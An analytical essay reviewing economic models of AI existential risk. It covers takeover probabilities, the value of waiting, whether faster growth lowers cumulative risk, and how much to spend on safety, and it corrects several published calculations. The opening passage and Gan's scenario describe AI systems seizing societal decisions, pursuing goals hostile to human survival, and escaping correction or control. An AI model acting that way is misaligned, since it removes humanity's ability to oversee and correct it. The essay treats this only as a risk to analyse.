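Growiec and Prettner replace Jones's single gamble with a sequence of events. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂, which in their view it must do for growth to explode, since slow human decisions would otherwise be the weak link. With probability p₃ its goals conflict with human survival from the start. If they do not, there is a probability p₄ that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change, so that it causes a catastrophe later. The probability of doom is

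p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If p₃ and p₄ are both 30 per cent, an AI takeover leads to doom with a probability of 51 per cent.

Their scenarios differ in how people die. An AI might pursue only something useless to humans, like the paperclips in a well-known thought experiment. Its goal might leave out a necessity such as fresh water, or include something lethal such as an irresistible drug. A well-meaning AI might overlook side effects that grow with the economy. It might also stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it. In the good outcome, which they call "cornucopia", the AI shares human goals and stays correctable, and people enjoy explosive growth without added risk.

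To compare these futures, Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover and between 5 and 40 per cent with one. Their main case has growth of 30 per cent and pure time preference of 3 per cent. The representative person would then build transformative AI only under these conditions:

| Form of the risk | Log utility | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate risk of extinction, none later | Risk below 45% | Risk below about 0.001% |
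| Certain extinction at a known date | At least 42 years away | At least 379 years away |
| Hazard rate that rises as consumption grows | Starts below about 0.9% a year and rises slowly | Never |

With log utility, the representative person would accept a rising hazard up to the level that gives humanity an even chance of dying out within about 45 years. At θ = 2, she would accept almost no risk. Growiec and Prettner regard θ = 2 as the realistic case and conclude that society should not build transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

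That conclusion depends on a questionable calibration. They set utility to zero at a consumption level of 1, which they describe as subsistence. They do not state today's consumption in the same units, but their results imply that it is about 47,000. If that means $47,000 a year, the calibration implies that life is worth living on anything above $1 a year. With log utility this matters little, because a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. At θ = 2, however, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with Jones's value of 6. Using Jones's value and leaving everything else unchanged raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.001 per cent to about 8 per cent. It also makes certain extinction acceptable if it is at least 85 years away, rather than 379.

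Another of their results cannot be right even on their own assumptions. They report that at θ = 2 the representative person would accept a 30 per cent risk of immediate extinction, plus a 30 per cent risk later for the survivors, if the later catastrophe were at least 1,785 years away. But someone who refuses an immediate risk of more than 0.001 per cent would refuse one of 30 per cent whatever happened afterwards, so the answer should be that she would never build it.

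Their qualitative point about timing still holds after these corrections. A delayed catastrophe can look acceptable to someone who discounts at 3 per cent a year, because everything after year 85 has less than 8 per cent of the total weight. They also find that, even with log utility, the representative person would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because an eighth of an income growing by 30 per cent a year would reach today's full level in about seven years.

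### The option to wait

All the acceptable risks above come from a choice between a dangerous AI and no such AI. Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower may be better, and that his calculations apply once waiting no longer helps.

A blog post for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, adds two features to Jones's simple model. It lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year while the AI is off, and it spreads the risk over time. The best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15 when utility is close to logarithmic, growth under AI is 10 per cent and the hazard rate is 1 per cent. At θ = 2, the best choice is never to switch the AI on, unless people discount the future by more than 7 per cent a year. Ordinary growth reduces the AI's added benefit and makes the future the AI endangers more valuable.

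The post then considers a six-month pause before an AI that would bring growth of 30 per cent. If the pause cuts the hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, it raises welfare, by up to 3.27 per cent, only when utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the hazard rate falls to 0.9 per cent. In the other cases, delaying growth lowers welfare by more than the added safety raises it. In August 2025 the author corrected a coding error in another table, on the ideal length of a pause, and found that pauses are worthwhile in more cases.

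Jones's one-off gamble shows more clearly what waiting can do. Suppose that AI would bring 10 per cent growth and no medical benefits, and that each year of preparation lowers the risk by about a tenth of its current level. The best waiting times are then:

| Risk if society goes ahead now | Log utility | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | No wait | 11 years, until the risk is 1.3% |
| 10% | 5 years, until the risk is 6% | 23 years, until the risk is 1% |

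At θ = 2, the limit in Jones's table is 4.9 per cent, so the 4 per cent risk would be acceptable and the 10 per cent risk would not. If society can wait, however, it should take neither gamble now and both later. Comparing a risk with Jones's limit is therefore not enough to justify either going ahead now or a permanent ban.

These waiting times assume that preparation works and that everyone waits. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent of its level each year, waiting would be worth much less. Money might also speed up the preparation, and Jones separately models how much to spend on it. Delay could also be dangerous, since *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that faster growth during a dangerous period can improve humanity's long-run chances of survival.

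### Whose risk and whose future

Modelling a single representative person leaves out disagreements between rich and poor. At θ = 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption instead of 6. With growth of 10 per cent and a hazard rate of 2 per cent, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 5 per cent of her consumption, which is less than the growth she would gain, so she would switch it on. The average American would not. Compared with constant consumption, infinite wealth would justify a risk of 29 per cent for her, 14 per cent for the average American and 7 per cent for someone twice as rich, but they would all face the same risk of extinction. The poorer person's choice also assumes that she would share in the growth, and she might prefer a safer way out of poverty, such as redistribution.

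The people who decide may also be unrepresentative. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few heads of AI companies could take the gamble for everyone, and that their business careers suggest they are unusually tolerant of risk.

Using one person's preferences also makes a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of a random 10 per cent of people, because each individual faces the same danger. But in the second case the survivors can have children and rebuild. Jones accepts that many people see extinction as worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

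How much lower depends on the weight given to people not yet born. Jones's richer model includes them, but with a total discount rate of 2 per cent, everything after the first century gets 14 per cent of the weight. If that rate falls to 0.55 per cent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at θ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and as the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so the AI would add little to their lives and might prevent them from being born.

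Longer lives reverse this result in Jones's model. With mortality halved and the same low discounting, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent. This is mostly because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster for ever and the total discount rate drops to 0.05 per cent. A constant stream of utility is then worth 2,000 times this year's utility, against 182 times without the AI. When Jones instead fixes the number of births per year and doubles the length of each life, the acceptable risk is 50 per cent. That is still very high, but it depends on counting the additional people alive at any time as a benefit.

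When utility has no upper limit, greater patience can also justify taking more risk. In Growiec and Prettner's log case, lowering time preference from 3 to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 45 to 88 per cent, because an economy growing by 30 per cent a year pulls ever further ahead of one growing by 1.75 per cent. This result assumes that growth continues at that pace for ever, which physical limits rule out. If both economies eventually reached the same limit, AI would only get people there sooner. For someone who cared equally about all generations, arriving sooner would be worth very little compared with the risk of never arriving, whatever the curvature of utility.

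## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total existential risk

Jones treats existential risk as a downside of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that growth and safety often don't conflict, because a world that develops faster may be more likely to survive in the long run. Aschenbrenner first made this case alone, in a 2019 draft written at Columbia University. In his model, inventors work on either ordinary technology or safety technology, and a larger economy faces more danger each year, but people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes the idea that getting rich faster makes each year riskier but leaves fewer risky years. Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth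 that leads to safety".

The economist Philip Trammell later joined him, and their December 2024 version makes two separate arguments. The first concerns how long the world spends at each level of technology, and requires no assumptions about what people want. The second concerns how much safety richer people would choose to buy.

### Time spent in danger

State risk is the risk from remaining at a level of technology. For example, a nuclear war could start in any year in which countries keep nuclear missiles ready to fire. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives cumulative risk, X, and the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X).

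A small advance dA takes dA ÷ (dA/dt) years, so the sum over time can also be written as a sum over levels of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The speed of progress is now in the denominator. If technology passes through every level twice as fast, X halves.

Suppose that the world faces a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year while it passes through a certain range of technology, and that the danger then ends. If the passage takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard X is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. If it takes 50 years, X is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78 per cent.

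The result is the same if more advanced technology is more dangerous. Let the hazard climb steadily from zero to 1 per cent a year across the range and then vanish:

| Year | Hazard, slow crossing | Survival so far | Hazard, fast crossing | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 97% | 0.5% | 94% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 88% | 1%, then none | 78% |
| 75 | 0.75% | 75% | None | 78% |
| 100 | 1%, then none | 61% | None | 78% |

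For the first 70 years, the faster-growing society is less likely to have survived. People living through the acceleration would see the danger rise and might conclude that accelerating was a mistake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that someone who cares mainly about the next few decades has a reason to slow down. The case for faster growth is strongest for people who care about the distant future.

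All this assumes that the danger eventually ends, or that the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, by making X finite. If the hazard is inversely proportional to A, for instance, X is infinite when A grows linearly with time but finite when A grows with the square of time.

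Permanent stagnation would keep the annual risk of existential catastrophe at its present level. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance of survival is 90 per cent after a century, 37 per cent after a thousand years and 0.005 per cent after ten thousand. Reversing past growth would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

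A stagnant society with a hazard of 0.001 per cent a year is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually, but it lasts 100,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten humanity's expected survival time if eternal survival is impossible anyway. The comparison also covers only balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk advances together.

### Risk from new discoveries

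Transition risk comes from moving to a new technology. A virology experiment might release a virus, or a company might switch on an AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. If fifty such discoveries lie ahead and each has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, whether they take ten years or a thousand. Jones's Russian roulette model has this structure.

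Speed matters again if simultaneous experiments are more or less dangerous than the same experiments done one at a time. Two laboratories working at once may share one team of inspectors, or a government may face a second accident before it has dealt with the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to

(dA/dt)^ζ

Dividing by dA/dt as before shows that total risk over a given range of technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ = 1, speed does not affect total risk. The table shows the chance of surviving all fifty discoveries if each carries a 1 per cent risk when discoveries are made at a pace of one a year.

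| ζ | One every two years | One a year | Two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 61% | 70% |
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 61% | 49% |
| 2 | 78% | 61% | 37% |

The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. Suppose that existing technology carries a state hazard of 0.5 per cent a year until the fifty discoveries are complete, and that ζ is 2. At a pace of s discoveries a year,

X = 50 × (0.5%/s + 1% × s)

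The first term falls with speed and the second rises.

| Discoveries a year | Years needed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.71 | 71 | 49% |
| 1 | 50 | 47% |
| 2 | 25 | 32% |
| 5 | 10 | 8% |

There is now a safest speed, 0.71 discoveries a year, at which the two terms are equal. A state hazard ten times as high would raise that speed to 2.2 a year, and one a tenth as high would lower it to 0.22.

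The paper's main conclusion has moved in this direction. In the December 2024 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that faster growth does not increase risk up to that rate. The business writer Web Smith quotes their reasoning in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), which is that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

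The safest growth rate is above zero, because a stagnant world keeps its present dangers forever. This claim is weaker than the claim that faster growth is safer, and easier to defend. Whether the safest rate is above or below today's depends on how large state risk is compared with transition risk, and nobody has measured either.

### How much safety richer people would buy

Technology has probably raised the hazard rate so far, and the argument about time spent in danger gives no reason to expect this to reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for a reason in economics. In their model, technology A is the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses what fraction x they actually do consume:

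C = Ax

They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or by paying to detect new diseases early. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ sets the scale, α measures how much technology adds to danger, and β measures how much danger falls when people consume less of what they could. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption constant and devote all the growth to safety, x halves and the hazard halves too.

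The planner gives up consumption until one more per cent would cost as much as it gains. The cost is the utility lost, and the gain is a lower risk of losing the whole future, whose value is v. The two are equal when

C^(1−θ) = βδv

where θ is the curvature of utility. In a poor society the left side is larger even at x = 1, so the planner makes no sacrifice and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future becomes more valuable, until it is worth starting to buy safety.

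After that point, the hazard depends on the curvature of utility, θ. If θ is above 1, v approaches a ceiling and the hazard falls in line with C^(1−θ). In the long run, each doubling of consumption cuts the hazard by half at θ = 2 and by 29 per cent at θ = 1.5. Cumulative risk is then finite and long-run survival is possible. With log utility (θ = 1), the hazard falls too slowly for cumulative risk to be finite, and with θ below 1 it never approaches zero.

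Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution first grows with income and then declines. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner does not need to care much about the distant future. Expected growth also justifies more protection today, because it makes the future more valuable.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve by simulating a world that starts in 1949, with θ at 1.5 and both growth and the discount rate at 2 per cent a year. In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks at nearly 0.2 per cent around 2050, and then declines. The chance of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent. But they chose the parameters to produce today's hazard and the date of the peak, so the simulation is not evidence that the danger will peak soon.

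The decline is also slow and expensive. In the long run the hazard falls by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. The model's formulas imply that, a century after the hazard peaks, people consume less than a third of what they could, though still about twice what they consumed at the peak. Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate because it omits the consumption that people forgo under safety regulation. Even so, it would have to be too low by a factor of many thousands to come near the share that people eventually give up for safety in the model.

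In this simulation, a ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A safety measure that cut the hazard by 3 per cent in every future year would raise it slightly more.

A lasting slowdown has a much larger effect. With the simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. In semi-endogenous growth theory, if the number of researchers is fixed and ideas are as hard to find as Jones estimates for the United States, technology grows only with the cube root of time. A society with a constant population and no machine researchers would therefore eventually suffer an existential catastrophe, even with the planner's best policy. So would any society whose consumption reached a physical limit, because in this model the hazard approaches zero only as technology advances without end.

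The planner's response also changes the results for transition risk. Once people are paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below

1 + β/(θ − 1)

which is 5 with the simulation's parameters. Without any policy, the limit was 1. But the higher limit assumes that one sacrifice of consumption protects against every experiment under way at the time. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new viruses, which works equally well however many laboratories might have released them. It is wrong for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this advantage of doing experiments together.

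### Safety that takes time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of growth that makes catastrophe certain. Suppose that safety improves with time rather than with technology, so that x falls as 1/(1 + t)², and that the hazard rate is proportional to Ax and starts at 1 per cent a year. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and the chance of surviving for ever is 98 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance of survival is 83 per cent after a century and 14 per cent after ten thousand years, and it eventually falls to zero. The hazard rate falls in both cases, but with faster growth it falls too slowly to keep total risk finite.

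Faster growth is harmful here because it speeds up technology without speeding up safety. Policy can be bad without causing this problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. But even if governments spent only a tenth of what they should at every level of technology, the hazard would still depend only on technology, though it would be higher than necessary. Passing through each level faster would therefore still lower cumulative risk, provided that cumulative risk is finite.

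A delay measured in years is more serious. Suppose that governments in the policy model, with the simulation's parameters, always apply the rules that would have been right 20 years earlier. At 2 per cent growth, technology is about one and a half times as advanced as the rules assume, and the hazard at each level of technology is 1.6 times what it would be without the delay. At 20 per cent growth, these figures rise to 55 and about 120. The faster-growing world passes through each level in a tenth of the time, but its cumulative risk is still more than seven times as high. This tenfold acceleration raises cumulative risk if the delay is longer than about 11 years. The calculation assumes that some safety policy is already in force and ignores changes in the value of the future. A growth explosion is therefore much harder to defend on safety grounds than a modest rise in the growth rate.

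The most pressing case is whether AI safety keeps up with AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that safety advances at a fixed speed and that danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of it. There is no risk if developers keep to the speed of safety, but if they always go faster, the gap keeps widening and disaster is certain. These results depend on the assumption that nothing can speed up safety work, which may be wrong if AI systems can do safety research themselves.

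*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models safety knowledge as something a company produces with its computing power. In the model, AI systems are dangerous both while they are in use and when a company builds a stronger one. The paper's scenario takes its numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control.

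If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development from 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous system for longer. But a year's pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points. The company's computing power grows while it waits with a fairly safe AI, so it then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability.

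Delay is far more valuable if safety research works as well as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. Suppose the company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can all go to safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 per cent. If safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than those judgements imply, the probability with the delay is 8 per cent.

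Gan stresses that these numbers are judgements and that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His results depend heavily on that quantity. People have good reason to want more time before stronger systems arrive if they think alignment research is making real progress and that the knowledge will carry over to those systems. They have much less reason if they think the research is getting nowhere, unless the time could be used for something else, such as building institutions.

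### Is this a time of perils?

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will later fall permanently to a very low level. There is reasonable evidence that the risk is high now. Researchers estimate from the record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species that the chance of natural causes driving humanity extinct is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The simulation's annual risk of 0.1 per cent, which matches a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, would be at least 870 times as high. Nobody can observe that risk directly, but people did not have nuclear weapons or the means to engineer viruses until the last century.

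The second part has much less support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that a long future is possible only if the hazard eventually falls. That is a reason to hope the hypothesis is true, but it isn't evidence that it is. Rich societies spend a growing share of their income on health, as the Kuznets curve would suggest. But health care mostly protects the people who buy it and their families, whereas almost all the benefit of preventing extinction goes to others.

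The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known critic of the hypothesis. According to *Summary*, a forum post about one of his papers, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model makes consumption the source of danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, and consuming less would not necessarily make engineered viruses less dangerous.

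Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers Thorstad's objection, since the hazard now rises with technology, but it does so only in part. The model still assumes that people can buy safety by giving up consumption, and that β is larger than α, so that the extra output from new technology is always enough to offset the extra danger. If β is smaller, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The objection then becomes a factual question about whether money can make dangerous knowledge safe. For pandemics it probably can to a considerable degree, through vaccines, air filtration and early detection, but it is hard to see what people could buy to protect themselves from an AI system that is already beyond human control.

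A reader of the 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises a related objection. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and even rich countries can fear it. This would remove the link between wealth and safety that the Kuznets curve depends on. The fear might even grow with wealth, since richer rivals can build more weapons.

An advantage of the model is that it produces a time of perils from a few assumptions about preferences and technology, without many predictions about particular inventions. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, the last of three posts on the 2020 draft, defends simple models of this kind as a way to understand complex systems without tying the explanation to specific mechanisms. However, the model cannot be used to work out where the world is on the curve, because its assumptions fit a peak in 2050 as well as one in 2500.

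A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that speeding through the danger stops being a good idea if the peak in risk is high enough. This objection to the state-risk argument is mistaken if the world has to cross the peak, because a higher peak increases the relative gain from crossing it quickly. If the dangerous period has a cumulative hazard of 3 at the present speed, the chance of surviving it is 5 per cent, and doubling the speed raises that to 22 per cent.

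But a high peak in the hazard is also a strong reason to delay entering the dangerous period until there is a safer way through it. With the present hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity could wait 1,500 years before running as much risk as it would by going through that period at the faster rate. If people used even a small part of that time to make the period safer, waiting would be much better than speeding up. The argument against waiting is that the present hazard may be higher than 0.1 per cent, or that nobody could stop the whole world from going ahead.

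Society has options besides speeding everything up or stopping. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* rejects the idea that freezing technology would keep society safe, but leaves open whether people should accelerate, stop, or develop protective technologies first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They add that their argument is no reason to oppose regulating dangerous technologies, because in their policy model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

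## How much to spend on reducing existential risk

In his paper on AI's existential risk, Jones assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks how much people should spend to make it less dangerous. He counts only the interests of people now alive, so the answer does not depend on how much future generations matter.

### The spending rule

Suppose everyone lives through a first period of some years. At the end of it, AI kills everybody with probability p. If it does not, people live out the rest of their lives, which are worth V to them. Out of an income y they spend x on safety and consume c = y − x, and they choose x to make

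u(c) + (1 − p(x))V

as large as possible. One more dollar for safety costs them the utility of a dollar's consumption, u′(c), and lowers the chance of losing V by −p′(x). At the best level of spending the two effects balance:

u′(c) = −p′(x)V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c·u′(c) gives

x/c = [−x·p′(x)/p(x)] × p(x) × [V/(c·u′(c))]

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the left side is s/(1−s), so

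s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is what people's remaining years are worth to them, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. For the risk, Jones takes 1 per cent over the next two decades. For effectiveness he considers 0.01 a plausible minimum, which means that 1 per cent more spending would cut a risk of 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. His rough figure is then

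0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this share of GDP "likely optimal". By March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

### The full model

The rough figure treats effectiveness as a fixed number, but it should change with the amount spent. Jones therefore adds an equation for how spending lowers the risk, which can be written as

p = p₀ × [1 − f + f(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

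Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and f is the part of it that spending can remove. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and s is the share of GDP spent on safety in each of those years. Finally, ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, p₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
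| Removable part, f | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that removed by a year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The curvature of utility is 2 throughout, and people discount the future by 1 per cent a year. Jones also allows for ageing. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live has only 30 left when the danger arrives. Together with discounting, this lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption.

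In the baseline, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years' GDP. Since each year's GDP halves the removable risk, the total risk drops from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
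| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
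| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than in the baseline both when it is less effective at reducing existential risk and when it is more effective. There is little point in spending money that barely reduces the risk, and when spending is very effective, a smaller amount achieves most of the risk reduction.

Jones also runs the model ten million times with parameters drawn at random from the ranges above. The best amount to spend averages 8.1 per cent of GDP, about half the baseline figure, mainly because it is zero in a third of the runs.

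| Simulation | Average spending | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counts too | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk anywhere from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Someone who is unsure of the parameters should average the benefits of each level of spending over all the runs and then choose a level. Averaging the best levels from each run is a different calculation and doesn't give that person the best policy.

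In this model nobody should spend anything if the risk is small enough or money does too little. The approximate condition is

ξ × T × (value of the removable risk) < 1

where the value of the removable risk is in years' GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk without spending is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the left side drops to 0.3 and zero is the right amount. Making either f or ξ five times smaller has the same effect.

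### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

A simpler calculation with the same numbers reveals a serious problem with these results. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk, which Jones values at 60 per cent of one year's GDP, or 6 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Nobody should pay more than that even to be certain of removing the full half point, yet people in the baseline pay 15.8 per cent a year to remove two-thirds of it.

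The cause is that the model counts the protection from ten years of spending on safety but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. If the payments last ten years, the value of life has to be compared with ten years' consumption, which makes the ratio a tenth as large. The rough figure of 1.8 per cent is also a share of one year's income, equivalent to 0.18 per cent a year for a decade.

With T at 10, counting the cost in every year has the same effect on spending as dividing the risk by ten:

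| Risk without spending | Best spending as Jones calculates it | Best spending with every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

Spending now to reduce existential risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that if the risk is 1 per cent, spending a year's GDP would cut it to 0.75 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, less than a third of a year's GDP per head.

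With this correction, every row of the table of variations falls to zero except the last, which becomes 4.9 per cent. Zero is the best amount to spend in about 85 per cent of the random runs instead of 33 per cent, and in about half of them when the risk can be as high as 10 per cent. The working paper's headline claims appear unchanged in the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), and Jones repeated the average of about 8 per cent in a January 2026 interview with Stanford GSB.

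The corrected result of zero doesn't show that society should spend nothing on AI safety. It depends on the baseline assumption that money buys very little safety, which is a guess about what spending a whole year's GDP could achieve. That guess is a poor guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars, which would presumably go to the best projects.

Jones's more modest claim does not depend on the model. He says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of American GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points to pay for itself. That is a tenth of the total risk if that is 1 per cent, but a fiftieth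 if it is 5 per cent, the median answer to one question in a large survey of AI researchers.

### What money can buy

The right amount to spend therefore depends on how effective the spending is. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows this in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* by rewriting the rule in dollars. The right amount is effectiveness times the $100,000 that each person would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk. If effectiveness is 0.01, the answer is $1,000, though Lashkari puts two question marks over that number. In Jones's baseline, effectiveness is 0.275 and spending is nearly $14,000 a person. Neither value for effectiveness is based on data.

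Lashkari also doubts that spending on safety is separate from the choice of how fast to develop AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. For example, a rule that delays the release of a powerful system improves safety partly through the delay itself, and people go without the extra output in the meantime.

Jones's baseline share comes to about $4.9 trillion a year, and safety research might not be able to absorb that much money. It is about sixteen times all AI investment in the United States when Lashkari spoke, which was about 1 per cent of GDP. Laboratories can buy more computers fairly quickly, but experienced safety researchers take years to train, so a sudden increase in funding would mostly raise their pay. The model includes no such limit and treats a dollar spent in the first year as exactly as useful as one spent in the tenth.

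A slowdown can absorb large sums because its cost is lost output and it needs hardly any extra staff. If slowing AI down is the main way to make it safer, sacrificing several per cent of GDP is at least feasible. But this reopens the earlier question of how much risk faster growth could justify, and answering it requires an analysis that does not take the path of AI as given.

The probabilities are also uncertain. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that leads people to plan for the worst case in a plausible range. If the risk were somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent, such a planner would act as if it were 10 per cent and spend heavily. However, the effectiveness of spending is just as uncertain, and a planner who also assumed the worst about that would conclude that spending was useless and spend nothing.

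### The Covid comparison

Jones begins his paper with the pandemic. Americans responded to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent by cutting back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

He gives the analogy only limited weight. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think that 4 per cent was the right amount. In an earlier study with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid all the deaths, assuming a death rate of 0.44 per cent. Spread over a decade, a one-off loss of 4 per cent is also only 0.4 per cent a year, far below the model's baseline.

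To judge whether the Covid precautions were worth 4 per cent of GDP, one would also need to know how many more people would have died without them. The 1.3 million Americans who died, about 0.4 per cent of the population, died in spite of the precautions. The effectiveness of spending is harder to judge for AI. Lashkari points out that Covid deaths were individual and easy to identify, and the costs of preventing them were well defined, whereas existential risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the investment would consist of.

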